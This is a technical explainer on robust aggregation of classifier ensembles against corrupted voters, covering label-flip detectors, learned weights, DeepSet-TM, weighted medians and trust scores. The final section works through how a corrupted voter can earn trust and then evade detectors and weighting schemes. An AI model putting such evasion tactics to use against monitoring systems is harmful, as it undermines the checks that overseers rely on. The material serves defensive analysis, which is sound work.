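Weights based on the record have a different weakness, because the formula assumes that a voter is equally reliable on every email. Suppose a corrupted filter reports its true output on 99% of emails and the wrong label on the 1% that the attacker cares about. Its accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.792 and its weight from 1.39 to 1.34. The server would need about 10,000 labelled emails for this drop in accuracy to reach two standard errors.

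### Finding a flipper without labels

True labels often arrive late or not at all. Shicht and Cassuto look for the faulty classifier in their error model by comparing the classifiers with each other over a batch of inputs. Counting each classifier's positive answers isn't enough, because if half of the inputs are positive, a classifier that flips every label still gives about the same number.

Their *blind* detector needs no prior information. It counts how often each classifier disagrees with the majority of the others and accuses the one with the highest count. If an honest classifier would disagree with the majority of the others at a rate $d$, flipping its labels with probability $\epsilon$ changes the rate to

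$$(1-2\epsilon)\,d + \epsilon.$$

The flipped labels also enter the majority against which the detector judges the honest classifiers, so their disagreement rates rise too. The formulas of Shicht and Cassuto give these rates for the faulty classifier and for each honest one:

| Ensemble | Faulty one flips 20% of labels | Faulty one flips all labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 classifiers, accuracy 0.7 | 43% against 40% | 61% against 45% |
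| 10 classifiers, accuracy 0.7 | 40% against 34% | 66% against 36% |
| 4 classifiers, accuracy 0.9 | 27% against 15% | 88% against 24% |

Detection is easier when there are more classifiers, when they are more accurate and when the faulty one flips more labels. Larger batches help by reducing sampling error. With 200 inputs, a disagreement rate of 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so chance can easily hide the 3-point gap in the first row. Quadrupling the batch halves the standard error. Shicht and Cassuto plotted the probability of correctly identifying the faulty classifier for accuracy 0.7 and batches of 200. It rose with the flip rate, and at high flip rates it was higher for 10 classifiers than for 4 or 6.

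Their other two detectors are *informed*: they use the rate $a_{ij}$ at which each pair of classifiers normally agrees, which the server can measure on training data. If one of the pair flips labels with probability $\epsilon$, the expected agreement falls to $a_{ij} - \epsilon(2a_{ij}-1)$. Solving for $\epsilon$ gives an estimate from the observed agreement $\hat a_{ij}$:

$$\hat\epsilon_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}-\hat a_{ij}}{2a_{ij}-1}.$$

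The first informed detector averages this over each classifier's partners and flags the classifier with the highest average. The expected average is $\epsilon$ for the faulty classifier and $\epsilon/(n-1)$ for an honest one, which has only one faulty partner. With nine classifiers and a flip rate of 40%, the averages are 0.40 and 0.05. The method works poorly when the classifiers are weak, because dividing by $2a_{ij}-1$ magnifies the sampling error. For independent classifiers of equal accuracy, this divisor is 0.64 at accuracy 0.9 but only 0.16 at accuracy 0.7.

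Both of these detectors always flag a classifier, even when every classifier is working. The second informed detector can flag none. It measures how unlikely each classifier's answers and agreements would be if that classifier were working normally, and flags the most anomalous one only if its measure exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more faulty classifiers. Larger batches reduce the misses, because a faulty classifier's average measure grows in proportion to the batch size, while the random variation grows only with the square root of the batch size.

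Shicht and Cassuto tested the blind detector on groups of four neural networks that classify handwritten digits as even or odd. For each batch, they chose one network at random, flipped some of its labels and blocked the network that the detector flagged. Accuracy without detection fell steadily as the flip rate rose. When the flip rate was high enough, the detector brought accuracy close to that of a server that always blocked the corrupted network.

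The loss of accuracy from false accusations does not show up in an ensemble of four. If the voters are independent and equally accurate, and ties are broken by coin toss, four voters are exactly as accurate as three, so blocking an honest one does not lower accuracy. With nine such voters of accuracy 0.8, blocking an honest one lowers the ensemble's accuracy from 98.0% to 96.7%.

None of these detectors works when a majority of the voters are corrupted. If five of nine filters flip every label, each honest filter has unusual agreement rates with five of its eight partners, while each flipper has them with only four, so the honest filters look worse. A few labelled emails would show which group is honest.

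### Three attacks against learned weights

Wang compares learned weights with the median and a trimmed mean on NSL-KDD, a dataset of network connections in which classifiers must detect intrusions. Ten classifiers report probabilities, and the attacker controls up to six of them. In the *constant-low* attack, a corrupted voter always reports 0.01. In the *label-flip* attack, it inverts its probability. In the *random* attack, it reports a uniformly random number, independent of its honest score.

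The weights use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) principle from auction theory, which rewards participants for how much they improve the result for everyone. To measure a voter's contribution, the server removes it and recalculates the weighted average of the others:

$$\Delta_i = \text{loss without voter } i - \text{loss with all voters}.$$

In the version that keeps learning, the server multiplies the voter's weight by $e^{\eta\Delta_i}$, where $\eta$ sets the learning speed, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. A voter that makes the ensemble worse loses weight. Its weight can approach zero but can't become negative, so the method comes to ignore a flipper's votes instead of reversing them to get useful information.

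These are the false-negative rates, the fraction of intrusions that each rule misses:

| Attack and corrupted share | Learned weights | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| Constant-low, 40% | 0.016 | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Constant-low, 50% | 0.016 | 0.216 | 0.268 |
| Constant-low, 60% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Label flips, 40% | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Label flips, 50% | 0.016 | 0.466 | 0.490 |
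| Label flips, 60% | 0.017 | 0.973 | 0.973 |

Wang describes the trimmed mean and the median as degrading under these two attacks, which suggests that random reports did much less damage.

Learned weights do far better than the other two rules at 60% label flips, but no rule that treats all voters alike can succeed there. Six of the ten reports are reversed, so the median gives a reversed answer. Learned weights succeed because they use labels that the other two rules don't have. The comparison is fairer at 40% label flips, where the corrupted voters are still a minority and the median misses 2.2% of intrusions, against 1.5% for learned weights.

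The result is useful in practice only if the server could have learned the weights in time, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of when it did. It first describes the weights as "learned on honest training data", then describes a calibration set that includes the corrupted voters' reports. The second account fits the results better. On an intrusion, a constant-low voter reports 0.01 and a flipped confident voter reports close to 0, so both attacks would cause nearly the same misses if the weights were the same. Yet at 60% corruption, the learned weights missed 1.7% of intrusions under one attack and all of them under the other. The weights must have differed between the two attacks, so they depended on the corrupted reports.

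The server must therefore be able to recognize each voter from one input to the next, and it needs correct labels for some inputs on which the corrupted voters are already misbehaving. Wang distinguishes static weights, which the server sets using separate validation data, from adaptive weights, which require the server to keep finding out the true outcomes. If an attacker takes over a voter after the server has set static weights, that voter keeps its old weight.

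With 60% constant-low voters, a server with labels could still rely on the four honest voters. A voter that always gives the same answer is uninformative, so the server could assign it zero weight. Wang's conclusion that a majority this large overwhelms any aggregation strategy is therefore too strong for a server with labels.

Corrupted voters may mask one another when the server removes only one at a time. If the three most confident filters in profile A report 0, the mean is 0.380. Removing one of them raises it to 0.428, which still gives the wrong decision, so a loss that counts only wrong decisions would penalise none of the three. Adding the distance from the correct answer to the loss would penalise them all.

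Honest voters can also lose weight for an error that attackers caused. In profile B, suppose two of the confident filters report 0, which lowers the mean to 0.494. Removing either of them corrects the decision, but so does removing any of the four honest filters at 0.40, because the mean of the other eight is then 0.506. If the loss counts only wrong decisions, all six filters lose the same amount of weight.

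In another experiment with ten voters, learned weights were much less effective. With five constant-low voters, they missed 64.6% of positive cases, compared with 92.6% for the median. Even without an attack, all the rules made more mistakes than on NSL-KDD, so the two experiments evidently differed in more than the attack.

Learned weights can do worse than equal weights when labels are scarce. On a credit-card dataset where about 1% of transactions are fraudulent, 50 training examples contain an average of about 0.5 fraudulent transactions. At that size, the ensemble missed 23.1% of the fraud with learned weights and 20.8% with equal weights. Learned weights did slightly better from 200 examples upwards.

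Learned weights can also concentrate influence in a few voters. Wang built an ensemble from four conventional classifiers and four differently prompted versions of an LLM. Four of the eight ended up with zero weight, while one LLM version (0.402) and one conventional classifier (0.293) together held about 70% of the weight. An attacker who later took over those two could force a negative decision on every input by making both report 0.

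### A network without voter identities

DeepSet-TM, the aggregator of Dhasade and colleagues, learns from labelled examples but keeps no record of individual voters. It is a neural network of a type called a DeepSet, which computes

$$\text{output} = \mu\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho(p_i)\right).$$

Here $p_i$ is voter $i$'s vector of class probabilities. A small network $\rho$ turns each report into another vector, the server averages these vectors, and a second small network $\mu$ turns the average into class probabilities. Swapping two voters can't change the result, because every report goes through the same $\rho$ and the average doesn't depend on order.

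Familiar rules are special cases. If $\rho$ and $\mu$ leave their inputs unchanged, the result is the mean. If $\rho$ turns each score into a hard label, the average is the share of positive votes. Training can find a rule between these two, such as one where $\rho$ reduces the effect of extreme confidence.

The server trains the network on labelled data that it has set aside, which was 10% of the training set in the experiments. Each training step works as follows:

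1. Choose a labelled input and collect the honest reports.
2. Choose a random group of up to $f$ voters and replace their reports with random ones.
3. Repeatedly adjust the false reports in the direction that increases the network's error, keeping them valid probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with several other groups and keep the most damaging result.
5. Adjust the network so that it does better on that result.

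With 17 voters and up to four corrupted, ignoring the order of voters within a group reduces this search from 61,489 possibilities to 3,213. Dhasade and colleagues found that a small sample of groups was enough.

"TM" stands for trimmed mean. After training, the server replaces the average in the formula with a trimmed mean, computed separately for each number that $\rho$ outputs. Trimming during training as well would have required more computation.

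The table shows some of its accuracies, in percent, next to the accuracy of the best of the four fixed rules for the same attack. The first six rows use 17 voters, four of them corrupted. The last two use more varied training data, with three corrupted voters out of 10 and five out of 25.

| Dataset and attack | Best fixed rule | DeepSet-TM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 27.8 | 48.2 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 44.9 | 49.6 |
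| AG-News, PGD | 55.3 | 83.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Loss Maximization | 63.3 | 61.0 |
| CIFAR-100, logit flipping | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| AG-News, Loss Maximization | 81.2 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-100, Loss Maximization, 10 voters | 62.6 | 56.3 |
| CIFAR-100, Loss Maximization, 25 voters | 70.7 | 65.7 |

In the main comparison, DeepSet-TM came first in 14 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack and lost the other four by at most 2.3 points. When Dhasade and colleagues varied the number of voters, it came first in 12 of 18 and lost the others by up to 6.3 points. They describe it as "never substantially worse" in that test, which is hard to reconcile with the 6.3-point loss with 10 voters. DeepSet-TM also loses a little accuracy when there is no attack.

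The largest gain, on AG-News under PGD, should be treated with caution because PGD did not find the most damaging reports. DeepSet-TM scored 83.2% under PGD but only 77.5% under the Class Prior Attack, which follows a fixed procedure. PGD searches for the most damaging reports, so it should have lowered accuracy at least as much. Worst-case accuracy on AG-News rose from 55.3% to 77.5%. The 77.5% is the lower of DeepSet-TM's two results, but an attack designed for this network could reduce its accuracy further.

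Dhasade and colleagues also tested the components separately, scoring each version by its lowest accuracy across five attacks. On CIFAR-100 the plain DeepSet scored 47.4%. Adding only the trimmed mean raised this to 67.0%, adding only adversarial training raised it to 65.1%, and adding both raised it to 68.0%. Either component alone gave most of the benefit. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding scores were 46.0%, 47.0%, 48.6% and 51.4%, so combining them mattered more there.

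### Weighted medians and trust scores

A server can also combine a record with the median by using the *weighted median*. It sorts the scores, adds up the voters' weights starting from the lowest score, and takes the score at which the total reaches half of all the weight. With equal weights and odd $n$, this is the ordinary median.

The ordinary median's guarantee carries over to the weighted median, with weight replacing the number of voters. If the corrupted voters hold less than half of the weight, the weighted median stays within the range of the honest scores.

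For the decision to stay correct, the honest voters on the correct side must hold more than half of the weight, because the weighted median gives the same decision as a weighted vote, barring ties. In profile B, one corruption overturns the ordinary median's decision. Suppose the four filters at 0.40 have missed this kind of spam before, so the server has halved their weights. The total weight is then 7, of which the five confident filters hold 5. One corruption leaves the correct side with 4, which is still more than half, so the attacker must corrupt a second filter to overturn the decision.

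Road vehicles that warn each other about hazards face a similar problem, because a vehicle with valid credentials can still send false reports. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) describes CREST, a system that weights each report by the sender's trust score, its distance from the hazard and the age of the report. CREST calculates a margin between "hazard" and "no hazard" and decides only when this margin reaches a threshold. Until then, the vehicle waits for more reports. If the vehicle reaches the hazard before CREST has decided, a policy chosen in advance determines what to do.

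A single report can change CREST's margin by at most the report's weight. To reverse a correct decision, attackers must move the margin from one threshold to the other, so their combined weight must be at least twice the threshold. Replacing an honest report can change the margin by up to twice the report's weight, because it removes one report and adds an opposing one.

CREST gets its labels from vehicles that reach the hazard, compare earlier reports with what they observe, and send ratings to a central authority. These witnesses can also send false ratings, and a plain median fails if attackers are a majority of the witnesses in one place. CREST therefore uses a weighted median that gives more credible witnesses more weight. In simulations with fourteen attacks, its decision error was 0.051, compared with 0.162 and 0.106 for two earlier systems.

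### A voter that behaves well until it is trusted

The attacker can respond to a system of trust by earning it. Suppose a corrupted voter knows the true labels, reports them correctly on 99% of emails and lies on the rest. Its accuracy of 0.99 gives it a log-odds weight of 4.60, more than three honest filters with accuracy 0.8 have together. These are the probabilities of a correct decision by nine voters on the emails that the attacker has chosen:

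| Corrupted voters | Majority vote | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.944 | 0.797 |
| 2 | 0.852 | 0.210 |
| 3 | 0.655 | 0 |

With two corrupted voters, the log-odds rule is right only if all seven honest filters are right. The corrupted voters have 48.6% of the total weight, so the weighted median's guarantee still holds, but a mistake by any one honest filter puts most of the weight on the wrong side.

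Capping the weights limits this damage. If no voter can have a weight above 1.39, the results in the last column return to those of the majority vote. However, an honest filter with accuracy 0.99 then counts no more than one with accuracy 0.8.

Comparing the voters with each other doesn't help identify the corrupted one. It disagrees with the majority less often than the honest filters do, because it is usually more accurate. The blind detector of Shicht and Cassuto would flag an honest filter instead.

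Adaptive weights eventually reduce a lying voter's influence, but perhaps too slowly. Wang sets the learning speed at $\eta=\sqrt{\ln n/T}$ for $T$ inputs, which is 0.047 for nine voters and 1,000 emails. If each lie counts as a loss of 1, a voter must lie 15 times before its weight halves relative to that of a voter with no losses. Wang also gives a guarantee that limits the ensemble's total extra loss to $2\sqrt{T\ln n}$, or about 94 in this example. The printed proof measures this extra loss against the best single voter, not the best combination. An attacker who needs only five particular emails to get through can succeed well within that limit.

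Discounting voters' past behaviour more quickly has mixed results. When the quality of the voters changed suddenly, Wang found that weights based on recent inputs reduced the false-negative rate from 0.152 to 0.119. In a later test with changes of different sizes, the same method did no better than static weights. Faster discounting also lets a voter that has sent false reports regain its weight sooner.

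Many trust systems, including the one behind CREST, punish a false report more than they reward a true one. Suppose a correct report adds 0.01 to a voter's trust and a wrong one subtracts 0.05. A voter then gains trust overall if fewer than one in six of its reports are wrong. An attacker who lies on one email in ten keeps gaining trust, while an honest filter with accuracy 0.8 keeps losing it. CREST reduces the penalty when an honest error in perception could explain the disagreement. One of Abasıkeleş-Turgut's fourteen attacks is called "trust-gated camouflage", but the overall error of 0.051 doesn't show how well CREST handled it.

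DeepSet-TM gives this attacker no advantage, because it doesn't use past reports. Two voters that have been accurate for a year have the same influence as two new voters that send the same reports. For the same reason, it can't learn to reverse the reports of a filter that has been wrong all year. Its adversarial training also covers only a preset number of corrupted voters.
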